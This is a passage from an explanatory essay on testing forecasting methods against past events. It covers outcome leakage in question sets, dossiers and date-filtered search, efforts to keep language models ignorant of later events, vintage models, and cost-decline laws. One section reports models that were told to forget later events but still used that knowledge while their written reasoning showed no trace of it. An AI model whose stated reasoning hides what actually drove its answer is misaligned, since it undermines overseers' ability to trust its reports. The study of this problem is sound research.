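Paleka and colleagues looked for such questions in published test sets. In one set, at least 3.8 percent of the questions had resolved early in a way that made forecasting unnecessary, and in another at least 10 percent were trivial for the same reason. Answering a tenth of the questions perfectly would improve a forecaster's average Brier score from 0.20 to 0.18. A researcher comparing two forecasting programs could mistake this modest gain for skill if only one of them exploited the pattern. Researchers can avoid the problem by keeping only questions for which every possible answer could be known by the day of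 the test. Questions about 1900 with a deadline in 1930 meet this condition because the deadline has long passed.

The outcome can also leak in when someone writes the questions afterwards. Some researchers have language models turn old news reports into questions that a person could supposedly have asked before the event. But news is mostly about things that happened. One question in such a set asked whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024. Nobody would think of asking that unless it had happened. Even weak classifiers (simple programs that sort questions by surface patterns) answered more than 80 percent of the set's yes-or-no questions correctly. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90 percent of the set was too specific for anyone to have asked in advance, though they admit that this is a subjective judgement. The set's makers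 had tried to balance it by altering questions slightly so that the answer became no, but this helped only in part.

Writers of questions about old technology make the same kind of mistake when they begin with a history book, because the book is mostly about inventions that mattered. Suppose ten new machines looked equally promising in 1900 and two of them spread widely. A modern writer produces a question about both successes and about only one of the eight failures. A participant who sees one of the three questions, and understands how the writer works, should put the chance of success at two in three. The honest figure in 1900 was one in five. She can reach a good score by reasoning about the writer. (The missing failures also distort any base rate calculated from the set, which is a separate problem.)

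To avoid this, the organiser can take the subjects from a source of the period, such as every machine described in one volume of an engineering journal, and write all the questions before looking up what became of any of them. The numbers in a question can also give away the outcome. The question about factory power used the year 1920, by which time motors provided just over half of the horsepower. A suspicious participant might guess that the organiser chose that year because of what had happened by then. If every question in the set looks twenty years ahead and uses the same thresholds, these numbers give her no clue to the outcome.

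### The signals that proved right

Fischhoff also had students rate how relevant each detail in a passage was to the outcome, on a seven-point scale. One detail in the Gurkha passage was that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who read that the British won rated it 5.8 on average, compared with 4.1 for those who read that the Gurkhas won and 4.3 for those who read no ending. To a reader who knows the British won, the reverses look like the lesson that made victory possible. An organiser who chooses extracts for a dossier also knows the ending, so she may keep this detail if the British won and cut it if they lost.

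The historian Roberta Wohlstetter, whom Fischhoff quotes, had noticed the same thing in her study of the attack on Pearl Harbor. It is easy to sort the relevant signals from the irrelevant ones after the event, but beforehand the signals are obscure and their meanings conflict.

In *Predicting history* (2019), Risi, Sharma and colleagues measured how far judgements of importance made at the time differ from later ones. They took nearly two million cables that the US State Department sent or received between 1973 and 1979. Decades later, official historians chose 1,723 of them, or 0.09 percent, for a published record of American foreign policy. The researchers estimated how important each cable had seemed at the time by scoring its markings, such as its secrecy level and whether it was meant for senior officials.

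The markings carried information. When half the cables in a sample were ones the historians had chosen, the score separated the two halves well. It did much worse on the full collection, where trivial cables vastly outnumber the rest. For 1979, at the cut-off with the best balance between hits and false alarms, the score picked out 770 cables. The historians had chosen 17 of those, and 151 others that the score missed. A computer model that also used the text and was trained on the historians' choices for earlier years picked out 200 cables, 27 of which the historians had chosen. One cable that the model ranked very low was part of a review of the department's policy against hiring gay people. It looked like routine administration in the 1970s, but historians now see it as an important moment in the history of gay rights.

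The philosopher Arthur Danto argued that even an observer who knew everything about the present could not say what later historians would find important, because their judgement depends on events that haven't happened yet. Risi, Sharma and colleagues conclude that he was largely right, but their figures probably understate how well contemporaries recognised what would matter. Officials who marked a cable secret were not trying to predict what historians would find important. The historians also had no reason to print every cable about an important negotiation, and 83 of the model's 173 false alarms concerned the same subjects as cables they did print. The study covers diplomacy, and engineers may be better or worse at recognising what matters in their own field.

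Even so, it shows how a dossier can leak the outcome when every document in it is genuine and correctly dated. A dossier on 1979 compiled from the historians' volumes would give participants 168 cables, and the markings on about nine in ten of them had not made them stand out. Officials at the time had to find those cables among some 321,000 others. Extracts from a modern history of factory power leak the outcome in the same way.

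A random sample would be fair but nearly useless, because a hundred cables drawn from the whole collection would have only about an 8 percent chance of including even one that the historians later chose. A better compromise is to let people of the time select the material. In 1979 a cable that stood out by its markings was about forty times as likely as an average one to end up in the published record, and an organiser can read the markings without hindsight. For technology, the organiser could use the articles that a journal put at the front, or the papers that an engineering society chose to discuss at its annual meeting. Participants would then read much that seemed important at the time but turned out not to be.

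Rewriting the material can also leak the outcome, though modern prose does not always reveal it. The Gurkha passage came from a history published in 1938, whose author knew that the British had won. Students who read it without an ending still put the chance of a British victory at only about one in three.

### Searching the past with today's search engines

Participants who do their own research avoid the organiser's choice of documents, but they need a search engine that hides everything after the vantage date. Google and DuckDuckGo let users restrict results by date. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested the two filters on 393 resolved Metaculus questions. They set the filter to the day each question opened and collected about 100 pages per question.

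About a third of the pages contained information from after that day. Google returned at least one page with a major clue for 71 percent of the questions, and a page that gave the answer outright for 41 percent. On DuckDuckGo the figures were 81 and 55 percent. A language model graded the pages. Its grades matched those of human graders exactly on 76 percent of a sample, and most disagreements were between neighbouring grades.

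For a 2021 question about whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024, the filter let through a database that first appeared in 2017 but whose editors kept adding launches through 2023. It also let through a 2016 article whose text contained nothing recent, but a list of related stories beside it mentioned a launch in December 2023. Another page gave 2020 as the date of its last update but reported that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. The subtlest case was a timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran from 1951 to 2025. It listed no war, so anyone answering a 2021 question about whether there would be one by 2024 could infer that there was none.

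Leaks were more common for earlier vantage dates. About 46 percent of the Google pages leaked for questions that opened in 2021, compared with 27 percent for 2025, probably because the older pages had had more time to change.

To test how leaks affect forecasts, El Lahib and colleagues gave a language model different sets of pages for 93 yes-or-no questions. With only clean pages, its average Brier score was 0.24, the same as with no pages at all. With only the pages that contained major clues or the answer, the score improved to 0.11. The experiment exaggerates the typical effect of leaks, however, because the researchers chose questions for which at least one page gave the answer, and showed the model the leaky pages without the 70 or so clean ones that would normally accompany them.

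Better filtering helps a good deal. *LEAF* (2026), a test for AI forecasters that supplies news events along with its questions, had 47 specialists look for leaks. They found leaks in 8.6 percent of events without a step that cross-checks facts and dates, and in 1.6 percent with it. *OracleProto* (2026), another system for testing language models on past events, filters search results in a similar way. In a sample of 10,000 filtered results, 1.37 percent still stated a fact from after the vantage date. If leaks were independent, a forecaster who read 20 results would have about a 24 percent chance of seeing at least one leak, though many leaked facts would have no bearing on the question.

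Deleting pages that leak the outcome can itself make the test too easy. Paleka and colleagues point out that a page may have pointed towards the wrong outcome before its editors updated it. A forecaster at the time would have read the old version and perhaps been misled, but if the filter removes the page, the forecaster in the test never sees that evidence.

The order of search results can also leak the outcome, even when none of the pages reveal it. A search for "wuhan" restricted to dates before December 2018 brings up the Wuhan Institute of Virology prominently, although Wuhan is a huge city and the institute became world-famous only with the Covid pandemic. The ranking reflects information from after the cutoff date. FutureSearch saves copies of pages before the outcome, which keeps out later edits, but El Lahib and colleagues note that its system still used live Google results to decide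 the order. A search that only counts matching words would avoid this problem but would probably find less. El Lahib and colleagues recommend saved copies, though they did not test how well these or the Internet Archive work.

### Obscure cases, disguise and period newspapers

Choosing obscure cases mainly keeps people from remembering the outcome. Fischhoff chose events familiar enough for students to judge sensibly and obscure enough that they would believe a false ending. He also reports five other experiments in which setting the possible outcomes in the past rather than the future made no difference to the probabilities people gave. This supports a basic assumption of retrodiction, that someone who doesn't know what happened can treat a past event much like a future one.

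Even in an obscure case, such as electric motors in the sawmills of one region, participants know how electric motors did in general. They may also wonder why the organiser chose it. If only one modern historian has written about the sawmills, the dossier may depend heavily on what that historian thought worth mentioning.

Disguising the technology can further reduce leakage. A forecaster who can't tell that the new source of power is electricity can't use her knowledge that electricity won, or look up the outcome online. But the organiser then has to write the evidence herself, and she chooses which facts to include with the outcome in mind. One safeguard is to have a colleague who doesn't know the outcome prepare the description from old documents.

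Period newspapers have nearly the opposite strengths. They preserve the wording of the time, and whole issues also show what editors thought important and how much space they gave to other topics. The printed text isn't revised later, but a participant who searches a digital archive still chooses search terms with a modern idea of what mattered. Newspapers don't prevent participants from remembering the outcome, or keep hindsight from influencing the choice of question. They also make it hard to disguise the case, since a front page shows the date and place.

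An organiser who uses newspapers can pair them with questions about obscure applications of a technology, chosen by a fixed rule from a period source. The outcome still leaks in one way, because participants will know that the technology eventually succeeded.

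## Can a language model be kept ignorant of the future?

Someone who knows that electric motors replaced steam engines can't unlearn it for an exercise. A language model, a program that learns from a large body of text to predict how a passage will continue, could be a better subject. Researchers can run it from the same vantage date a thousand times, changing one document or one instruction, and nothing carries over from one run to the next. A model also has a knowledge cutoff, the date when its training text ends. A model with a cutoff of 1900 can't draw on the events of 1919, because its training text doesn't include them.

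FutureSearch's *Backtesting with LLMs* places language models between formulas and people in how easily they can be backtested. A formula for picking cheap shares contains no information about the world, so a researcher can run it on prices from any year. Investors have backtested strategies based on Warren Buffett's ideas, but nobody can backtest Buffett himself, because he can't forget what markets did. Language models can't forget either, but they can be tested on events from after their training cutoffs. Since the better models usually have cutoffs within the past year, FutureSearch considers a backtest over a few months feasible. Going back further requires older and much weaker models.

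Technology transitions take longer than a few months. To use earlier cases, researchers can tell a modern model to ignore later events, hide the clues that would identify a case, or train a new model only on old text.

### Telling a model to forget

The easiest method is to tell the model to ignore what it knows about later events. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested this on nine models with 477 resolved Metaculus questions. About 200 of the questions had resolved before any of the models' training cutoffs, so the models had probably read the answers. The other 276 had resolved after all of the cutoffs. The researchers told the models to use only what was known before 1 January 2023. If the models could follow this instruction, they should have forecast the older questions no better than the newer ones.

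The models forecast the older questions much better than the newer ones. The instruction closed 48 percent of the gap in Brier scores. The remaining gap was 0.086 for models trained to reason at length and 0.064 for the rest. The newer questions were only slightly harder, since people on Metaculus scored 0.232 on the older ones and 0.243 on the newer ones in the first two weeks after each question opened.

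The instruction closed 91 percent of the gap on business questions but only 33 percent on politics and geopolitics, perhaps because elections and wars appear so often in the models' training data. If so, it would be harder to make a model ignore the widespread adoption of electricity than a percentage in the 1919 census.

A model's written reasoning does not reveal whether its answer depends on knowledge from after the permitted date. When Li and colleagues had the models reason step by step, more than 98 percent of the written reasoning mentioned nothing from after that date, yet the gap did not shrink. One model was asked how likely it was that Russia and Ukraine would have a lasting ceasefire by the start of 2024. It reasoned that such ceasefires are rare, took 10 to 20 percent as a rough historical anchor, and answered 4 percent. That reasoning mentions no later events, but knowledge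 that the war went on may have lowered the answer. Fischhoff's students had the same trouble when they tried to answer as if they had not read the ending.

### How much of the advantage is memory?

A model can do better on older questions without having memorized any of the answers. Someone who stopped reading newspapers in December will forecast January better than the following August, because her knowledge becomes outdated. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) calls this legitimate advantage recency. The study scored five leading models only on questions that had resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so the models could not have read the outcomes. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier half of the questions, by up to 0.061 on the Brier scale. The usual before-and-after check would wrongly flag all four for leakage.

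More data would not solve the problem. Write m for the Brier score that a researcher observes on questions from before the cutoff, m₀ for the score the model would have earned honestly, and L for the improvement due to memory:

m = m₀ − L.

The researcher sees only m. If m is 0.13, L could in principle be anything from 0 to 0.87, since no Brier score can exceed 1. Adding another ten thousand questions would measure m more precisely but would not reduce the uncertainty about L.

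To estimate L, the researcher needs information from outside the test, and the training cutoff can supply some. A model's grasp of current affairs fades gradually, but its memory of outcomes ends where its training text ends. If scores suddenly get worse between questions that resolved just before the cutoff and those that resolved just after it, that is a sign of memory. This comparison measures leakage only near the cutoff, and a model may remember more or less about events several years earlier.

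A second model can also serve as a control if its knowledge goes out of date at the same rate and it was not trained on any of the outcomes. Suppose the tested model's Brier score worsens by 0.08 from the older questions to the newer ones, and the control's worsens by 0.05. The extra 0.03 is the estimate of L, which the researcher adds back to the tested model's score on the older questions. The estimate depends on how well the control matches the tested model. Zhang and Stadie found no significant leakage in one model when they used GPT-5 as the control, but the estimate rose to 0.055 when they used the much weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo.

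Even a faint memory of the outcome can greatly improve a model's Brier score. If memory moves a forecast a fraction w of the way from its original value to the outcome, the score falls by a share w(2 − w). For example, a model that would give 30 percent to an event that happened, if it had no memory of it, has a Brier score of 0.49. If a vague memory moves the forecast halfway to certainty, to 65 percent, the score drops to 0.12, which is three quarters of the improvement that perfect memory would give. The absolute drop is largest when the outcome was a surprise, and a test of technology forecasting most needs to include surprises.

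Zhang and Stadie tested their methods by planting leaks. They trained two copies of a model on the same 95 million tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one), including news-style documents about 988 questions. They left the outcomes in one copy's documents and removed them from the other's. With one document per question, the leaky copy's Brier score improved by about 0.01 relative to the clean copy's, and with 64 it improved by 0.063. The leaky copy showed a jump of 0.052 at the right date, while the clean copy showed almost none. But the jump was about twice the true average effect of 0.024. Most of the planted outcomes were "no", so the leaky copy had learned to lean towards "no", which worsened its scores on questions after the cutoff and made the jump larger. A jump is therefore more reliable as evidence of a leak than as a measure of its size.

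Four commercial models showed no significant jump at their own cutoffs, though the tests would probably have missed any leak smaller than 0.05 to 0.11. GPT-5.5 showed a jump of 0.078 in a separate comparison with forecasts that related models had made in real time.

The 52 percent reported by Li and colleagues comes from a before-and-after comparison, so some of it is therefore probably recency. But they also tracked two models quarter by quarter. GPT-5.1's score worsened by about 0.13 at its cutoff in September 2024, and DeepSeek-V3.2's worsened by about 0.17 at its own cutoff a few months later. Neither harder questions nor slowly fading knowledge would easily produce sharp breaks on different dates, although quarterly averages are coarse. Telling a model to forget seems not to work, though nobody knows exactly how much memory is left.

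### Missing facts and missing foresight

A model that doesn't know the outcome can fail for lack of information or for lack of judgement. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, tried to separate the two. They turned 4,760 scientific advances published between January 2024 and March 2026 into questions about whether each would happen, by what method, and when. On a sample of 500 advances, they compared models with no web search, with search restricted to information from before the cutoff, and with unrestricted search. The knowledge gap is the gain from adding the restricted search, and the forecasting gap is the further gain from lifting the restriction.

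The knowledge gap was usually larger than the forecasting gap for advances from before a model's cutoff, and usually smaller for later ones. When GPT-5.4 predicted the dates of later advances, for example, old information improved its score by 0.07 and a free search improved it by a further 0.44, on a scale where naming the exact month earns 1. But a free search can find the published paper, so even an ideal forecaster would have a forecasting gap, and the size of the gap doesn't show how much better the model could have done. For advances from before the cutoff, the restricted search may also have found the papers themselves, which would inflate the knowledge gap.

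Every model dated the advances too late, with median errors from four months to more than two years. Models may underestimate AI progress, but the errors may also reflect how Wu and colleagues chose the events, because every advance in the set had happened by March 2026. Suppose a forecaster in 2024 rightly thinks that each of a hundred advances could come at any time in the next ten years. If a researcher later asks only about those that came within two years, all of the forecaster's dates will look late.

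Models were also close to chance at predicting whether an advance would happen, even for advances that predated their cutoff. GPT-5.4 got about half of these questions right, whether the advance came before or after its cutoff. Training on obscure scientific results evidently did not help much, which fits the idea that models mainly retain information about famous events.

### Freezing the documents

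A model can also learn the outcome by searching the web. To prevent this, FutureSearch built Bench to the Future 2 (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*). The benchmark has 1,417 questions that the company asked in October 2025 and that had resolved by December. For each question, the company stored about 10,000 web pages, and the forecasting programs can search only these.

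With this shared library, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best Brier score when each model did its own research, 0.131 against 0.143 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. When both received the same ready-made research summaries, Gemini scored better, 0.141 against 0.153. Opus's lead apparently came from finding better information rather than judging it better.

Frozen pages also allow a fairer review of mistakes. Human experts examined 130 of the worst forecasts by Opus 4.6. Hindsight makes any missed outcome look like a bad forecast, so the sample included questions on which a stronger program had done much better, also without access to the outcome. The experts found significant reasoning errors in only 24 of the forecasts. One recurring error was relying on a base rate after something had disrupted the process that produced it. This is also an obvious risk when a new technology arrives.

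Freezing the pages doesn't remove what a model learned in training. Claude Opus 4.7, whose cutoff is January 2026, appeared to use information from after October 2025. Each new generation of models therefore makes the old questions unusable, and FutureSearch has to keep writing new ones. Its next set, BTF-3, requires numeric forecasts as well as probabilities. It has 392 numeric questions, according to Epoch AI.

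Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, tried to measure how much each kind of leak contributes. They split a model's written reasoning into single claims, looked up when each became public, and weighted each by how much it moved the forecast. On questions whose answers the models could not have remembered, claims from after the vantage date made up less than 1 percent of the total weight without search, and 17 to 19 percent with date-filtered search. On older questions without search, they made up 1 to 5 percent. Search looks like the bigger problem by this measure, which covers only the claims that a model writes down. The measure probably understates leakage from memory, because Li and colleagues found clean reasoning alongside leaked forecasts.

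### Changing the names and dates

If researchers can't make a model forget an event, they can try to stop it from recognising the event. In *SocietyBench*, Wang, Bian and colleagues (2026) disguised five recent stories, including the American dispute over TikTok and the escalation of American tariffs. They replaced every name and moved all the dates in a story by the same amount, up to 180 days, which kept the intervals between events intact. They then tested whether three language models could identify the original story, and did not use any version that one of the models identified.

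GPT-5.5 did best, scoring 75 out of 100, where always answering 50 percent scores 50. Half of the score depends on the average absolute error of the probabilities, which rewards overconfidence, as in the earlier example of reporting a 70 percent belief as 100 percent. The models ranked in the same order when Wang and colleagues rescored the answers with proper scoring rules.

Restoring the real names and dates improved the probability scores by only one point on average. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models were not relying on memory for these questions. The scores would also have barely changed if the models had recognized the disguised events, but the failed attempts at identification count against that. Another possibility is that the models knew little about such recent events under any name, in which case the result doesn't show how well the disguise would work for events they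 had memorized.

The disguise works for a dispute at a university library because there have been many like it, but electrification would be as hard to disguise from a model as from a person. The set also has 25,364 probability questions but only five stories, so a model that happens to interpret one story well does better on thousands of questions.

### Models that have only read old text

The more thorough solution is to train a model only on text written before the events it will forecast. The AI researcher Owain Evans, in the talk *Vintage Large Language Models*, proposed models with cutoffs of 2019, 1900 or even 200 AD. A 2019 model could forecast the next five years, including the first months of the pandemic, when human forecasters often went wrong. A 1989 model could be asked to reinvent the web. To save money, a developer could train one model on text up to a certain year, keep a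 copy, and continue training the original on later text.

Several such vintage language models now exist. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes talkie, the largest its makers know of. It has 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and they trained it on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM, which has 7 billion parameters, on text from 1700 to 1913. Their paper, *A Language Model from 1913*, also describes Ranke-4B, a family of models from a team of economic historians with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946. With a family like this, a researcher could ask the same question of models with successively later cutoffs and see how the forecast changes as evidence accumulates.

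To see how the future looks to talkie, Levine and colleagues took nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times* and measured how surprising the model found each one. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, and multiplying these together gives the probability of a whole passage. The measure is

bits per byte = −log₂ P(text) / length of the text in bytes,

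where a byte is about one letter. Each extra bit means that the model considered the text half as likely. Dividing by length keeps long descriptions from looking surprising simply because they are long.

Average surprise rose after 1930, especially for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Luo and colleagues tested several vintage models on 2,344 events from Wikipedia and found a similar rise around the models' cutoffs. Llama 3.1, a modern model presumably trained on text about all of the events, showed no rise. This makes it unlikely that the rise occurs just because descriptions of more recent events are harder to predict.

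### Why surprise is not a forecast

The sentence "Electric motors now drive most American factories." is 50 bytes long. At 1.2 bits per byte, its total surprise is 60 bits, so the model gives it a probability of 2⁻⁶⁰, or about one in a quintillion. This is the chance that a text will continue with exactly these words, rather than with another wording of the same fact or a different subject. It is not the chance that motors will drive most factories. If "few" replaced "most", the sentence might be just as surprising.

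Unfamiliar names also raise surprisal. In 1930 anyone could have predicted a presidential election in 1952, but a report of it would have high surprisal for talkie because it would be full of names missing from the training text. The rise in surprisal after the cutoff shows that the training text does thin out there, but it doesn't show which events the model would have predicted.

To get a forecast, a researcher can ask the model a yes-or-no question and compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next word. If "yes" gets 0.3 and "no" gets 0.1, the forecast is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 75 percent, and the researcher can give it a Brier score. Zhang and Stadie get forecasts from their twin models this way. The forecast may change with the wording of the question, so it would be wise to average the forecasts from several wordings.

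*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models, including talkie, can answer as a writer of a given period would, for instance an Indian historian in the 1920s. Its Brier scores measure how much probability a model gives to genuine period answers compared with wrong or anachronistic ones, not how accurately it forecasts. The vintage models scored best, but commercial models did better when the models had to write their own answers. A vintage model may therefore hold more period knowledge than it can express, which is a reason to read its probabilities directly instead of asking it to argue for a forecast.

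### Has one forecast a technology?

Levine and colleagues suggest testing whether vintage models can come up with inventions from after their cutoffs, such as the helicopter, Turing's 1936 paper on computation and the xerographic copier, but they report no results. They found that vintage models can write one-line computer programs after seeing a few examples, but that shows how well the models learn something new, not whether they could have foreseen computers. Luo and colleagues mention forecasting from the past as a possible future use of their model. Neither team reports a test in which a vintage model forecasts the spread of electricity, computing or any later invention.

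Such a test would not be hard to set up. GPT-1900, one of the models that Luo and colleagues compared, was trained on text written before 1900, close to the vantage date of the factory-power question. A researcher could give it that question and compare its score with those of the straight line and the S-shaped curve. One good score could be luck, so she would need to repeat the test on many other technologies, including failures. For more recent transitions, she could use models that researchers built for backtests in finance, which have cutoffs in every year from 2000 to 2024.

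The researcher would first have to check for leaks. An earlier version of talkie could describe Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, and the current one still contains some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. Information about the American Civil Rights Act of 1964 leaked into TypewriterLM. Luo and colleagues traced this leak to a catalogue that can date a journal by the year it began, so later volumes of a journal founded before 1913 could end up in the training text.

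Their test for leaks asked each model to explain historical events and say when they happened, and a language model graded the answers. Each model got at most 0.1 percent of the events after its cutoff fully correct. But TypewriterLM got only 6 percent of the events before its cutoff fully correct, and talkie 35 percent. A model that can't recall text it was certainly trained on may also fail to recall what leaked. Leaks too small to produce a correct answer could still improve its forecasts.

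### Small models and thin archives

Vintage models are also weak. On an easy set of school science questions, talkie answered 56 percent correctly and TypewriterLM 43 percent, while a modern model with only 4 billion parameters reached 77 percent. If a vintage model failed to predict the electric factory, the signs might have been missing in 1900, or the model might have been too weak to detect them. A success would be more informative, as long as no later information had leaked into the training data.

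The makers can improve the models only so far. Evans estimates that a modern model needs perhaps 50 trillion words. Levine and colleagues think they could gather well over a trillion tokens of historical text, which should be enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Much of this text is also full of scanning errors. In their experiments, training on ordinary machine transcriptions was only 30 percent as efficient as training on human ones, and simple cleaning raised this to about 70 percent. Newer transcription programs make fewer errors but sometimes insert modern facts.

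The archives are also lopsided. Nearly 98 percent of TypewriterLM's text comes from books in Harvard's library, so it includes few of the newspapers and trade journals in which engineers argued about motors. The training text for talkie does include newspapers, scientific journals and patents. Evans points out that people never wrote down much of their practical engineering knowledge, and that what survives depends partly on what later generations cared about, which means that even perfectly dated text carries a little hindsight.

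Teaching a vintage model to hold a conversation can also expose it to modern influence. Levine and colleagues used one modern model to grade talkie's answers and another to chat with it, and they acknowledge that this made its behaviour less authentic. Luo and colleagues restricted TypewriterLM's practice answers to words found in the old source passages, plus common words such as "the". Forecasters can avoid the problem by using a version of the model without conversation training.

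### Would the result apply to people?

If a vintage model forecast old technologies well, that would show that the text of the time contained useful signs, but not that a person could learn to spot them. The model is trained on more text than anyone alive in 1900 could have read, and it doesn't improve with practice as a person can, since each run starts from the same state.

Wu and colleagues gave human participants and GPT-4o identical evidence about 100 advances in AI. The participants correctly predicted whether an advance would happen 73 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for GPT-4o. Some participants may have partly remembered the answers, because they took part after many of the advances had been published and were only told to skip those they recognised. GPT-4o was also well behind the best models by then.

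Forecasting advice doesn't even carry over reliably from one model to another. Liptay and colleagues added forecasting tips to the models' instructions. The tips improved Gemini 3.1 Pro's Brier score from 0.141 to 0.129 when it was given the same research summaries. Opus 4.6, which did its own research, scored 0.131 with or without the tips. Finding out whether a tip helps people will therefore require testing it on people.

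A vintage model could still help an organiser prepare the exercise. She could give it the dossier on factory power and then a set of articles picked at random from the same journals. If the dossier moved its forecast much closer to what happened than the random articles did, she would have reason to suspect that she had chosen the documents with hindsight.

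## Which forecasting methods would have worked on earlier technologies?

Formulas are easier to backtest than people or language models, and researchers have tested trend rules on the prices of dozens of products, from beer to memory chips. In studies of forecasts that people made, the share that came true ranges from about one in seven to about three in four.

The disagreement is partly because technology forecasting covers several tasks. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) lists predicting whether and when an invention will appear, how well it will perform and how fast it will spread. A method that predicts prices well may be useless for predicting inventions.

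### Two laws of falling cost

Gordon Moore, a former head of the chip maker Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Researchers now use the name "Moore's law" for a broader claim, that a technology's cost falls by a constant percentage each year:

cost in year t = C × e^(−rt)

Here C is the starting cost and r is the rate of decline. At r = 0.10, the cost falls by about 10 percent a year and halves about every seven years.

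Theodore Wright proposed a different rule in 1936, after studying how aeroplanes were made. Under Wright's law, the cost depends on how many units the industry has ever made:

cost after x units = C × x^(−w)

C is now the cost of the first unit, and every doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^(−w). *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) estimated w at 0.38 for solar panels, so each doubling of cumulative output cut their price by about 23 percent.

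The usual explanation for Wright's law is that manufacturers learn by doing. If so, a government could make a technology cheaper by buying more of it. Under Moore's law, the cost falls on the same schedule no matter how much anyone buys.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested both laws and four variants on 62 technologies, with 10 to 39 years of data on each. They picked a past year, fitted each law to the earlier data, and forecast the cost in every later year on record, then repeated this from the next year. They measured error as the difference between the logarithms of the forecast and actual costs, so a forecast of twice the actual cost counted the same as a forecast of half the actual cost.

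| Law | What the cost depends on | Result of the hindcasts |
|---|---|---|
| Wright | All output so far | Best forecasts |
| Wright with a lag | All output up to the year before | Close to Wright |
| Moore | The year | Nearly as good, a little worse at long range |
| Goddard | This year's output | Worse at short range |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | This year's output and all earlier output | Worse at long range |
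| Nordhaus | The year and all output so far | Fitted the past well but forecast badly |

The Nordhaus formula, which combines Moore's law and Wright's law, did so badly that Nagy and colleagues left it out of the final comparison. When output grows steadily, it is hard to tell from past data how much of the fall in cost is due to time and how much to output. The formula can therefore weight the two in a way that fits the past well but forecasts badly. A historian risks the same overfitting when she tests a theory on the war she drew it from.

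For the other five laws, errors grew steadily with the forecast horizon. A typical forecast was off by a factor of roughly 1.1 after one year, 1.5 after ten years and 3 after twenty. Errors differed about ten times as much between technologies as between laws. Beer, sodium, sugar and aluminium were among the easiest to forecast.

Moore's law and Wright's were so close because output grew roughly exponentially in almost every case Nagy and colleagues examined. Sahal had pointed out decades earlier that if cumulative output grows at a steady rate g while cost falls at a steady rate r, both laws hold at once, with w = r/g. The solar figures from Lafond and colleagues fit this formula well. The price fell by 12.1 percent a year (in logarithms) and cumulative output grew by 31.8 percent a year, and 0.121/0.318 is 0.38. To tell the two laws apart, researchers would need technologies whose output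 stalled or jumped, and the data contain few of those.

The comparison also favours Wright's law. Using it in 1980 to forecast the cost in 1990 requires figures for output in the 1980s. Lafond and colleagues supplied the true figures, which is common practice in this field but would count as outcome leakage in a retrodiction exercise. Even with this help, Wright's law did only slightly better than Moore's on their 51 technologies. Someone who wants to know the price in a given year might therefore as well use Moore's law, which doesn't require a forecast of output.

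Wright's law is more useful for estimating what would happen to the price if output grew twice as fast. But this works only if making more of a product causes its cost to fall. Lower prices could also increase output, since people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper, and the hindcasts can't separate the two effects.

### How wrong will the trend be?

A single figure for the price in twenty years is little use without a margin of error. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large the margin should be and checked it against past forecasts. They treated cost as a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm of the cost changes by a fixed amount, the drift, plus a random shock:

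log cost this year = log cost last year + drift + shock

The shocks are permanent, so if a shortage raises the price by 10 percent, the forecast for every later year rises with it. An ordinary trend line would instead have the price return to its earlier path. To forecast τ years ahead, Farmer and Lafond added the average past yearly change to the latest cost τ times.

The forecast can go wrong in two ways. Future shocks accumulate, and if the yearly shocks have a standard deviation of K, then τ years of them have a variance of K²τ. The forecaster may also have the drift wrong, because she estimates it from only m past changes. Her estimate has a variance of K²/m. She multiplies the estimate by τ, which multiplies its variance by τ². Adding the two parts gives

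error variance = K²(τ + τ²/m).

Suppose K is 0.15, roughly the figure for solar panels, and a forecaster with 15 years of data looks 20 years ahead. The bracketed term is 20 + 400/15 = 46.7, the variance is 1.05, and the standard error is 1.02, which corresponds to a price a factor of 2.8 above or below the forecast. More than half of the variance comes from not knowing the drift, so a longer record would help a good deal.

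Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies. They used only six years of data for each forecast, which let them make 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, and the squared errors turned out about twice as large as the formula predicted. The shocks, it seems, are not independent. A year in which the cost falls unusually fast tends to come before another such year, so the errors pile up instead of cancelling out. To allow for this, they let each year's change include a fraction θ of the previous year's shock, and the error variance became

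K²/(1 + θ²) × [−2θ + (1 + 2(m − 1)θ/m + θ²)(τ + τ²/m)].

With θ = 0.63, the predicted errors matched the real ones at nearly every horizon from one year to twenty. In the solar example, the standard error rises from 1.02 to 1.38, which is a factor of 4.0 in either direction. The factor rises to about 4.5 once the forecaster allows for the uncertainty from estimating K on the same 15 years of data.

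However, they chose 0.63 because it made the errors match. When they estimated θ directly from the price records, the average was about 0.25, which makes the predicted errors too small. It is still a good sign that one value fit twenty horizons, since it was possible that none would. But the test would be more convincing on prices they hadn't used to choose θ.

For someone interested in timelines, the margin is easier to grasp in years. If a technology gets 10 percent cheaper each year, a factor of 4.0 in price is about 14 years of progress. So a forecaster who says that solar panels will reach a certain price in twenty years should not be surprised if they reach it a decade early or late. Memory chips were more erratic, with a K of 0.38, and the same calculation gives a factor of 33. But their cost fell so fast, by about 45 percent a year in logarithms, that this is less than eight years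 of progress. Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies generally had larger shocks, which makes their prices harder to forecast, though the dates when they will reach a given price may not be.

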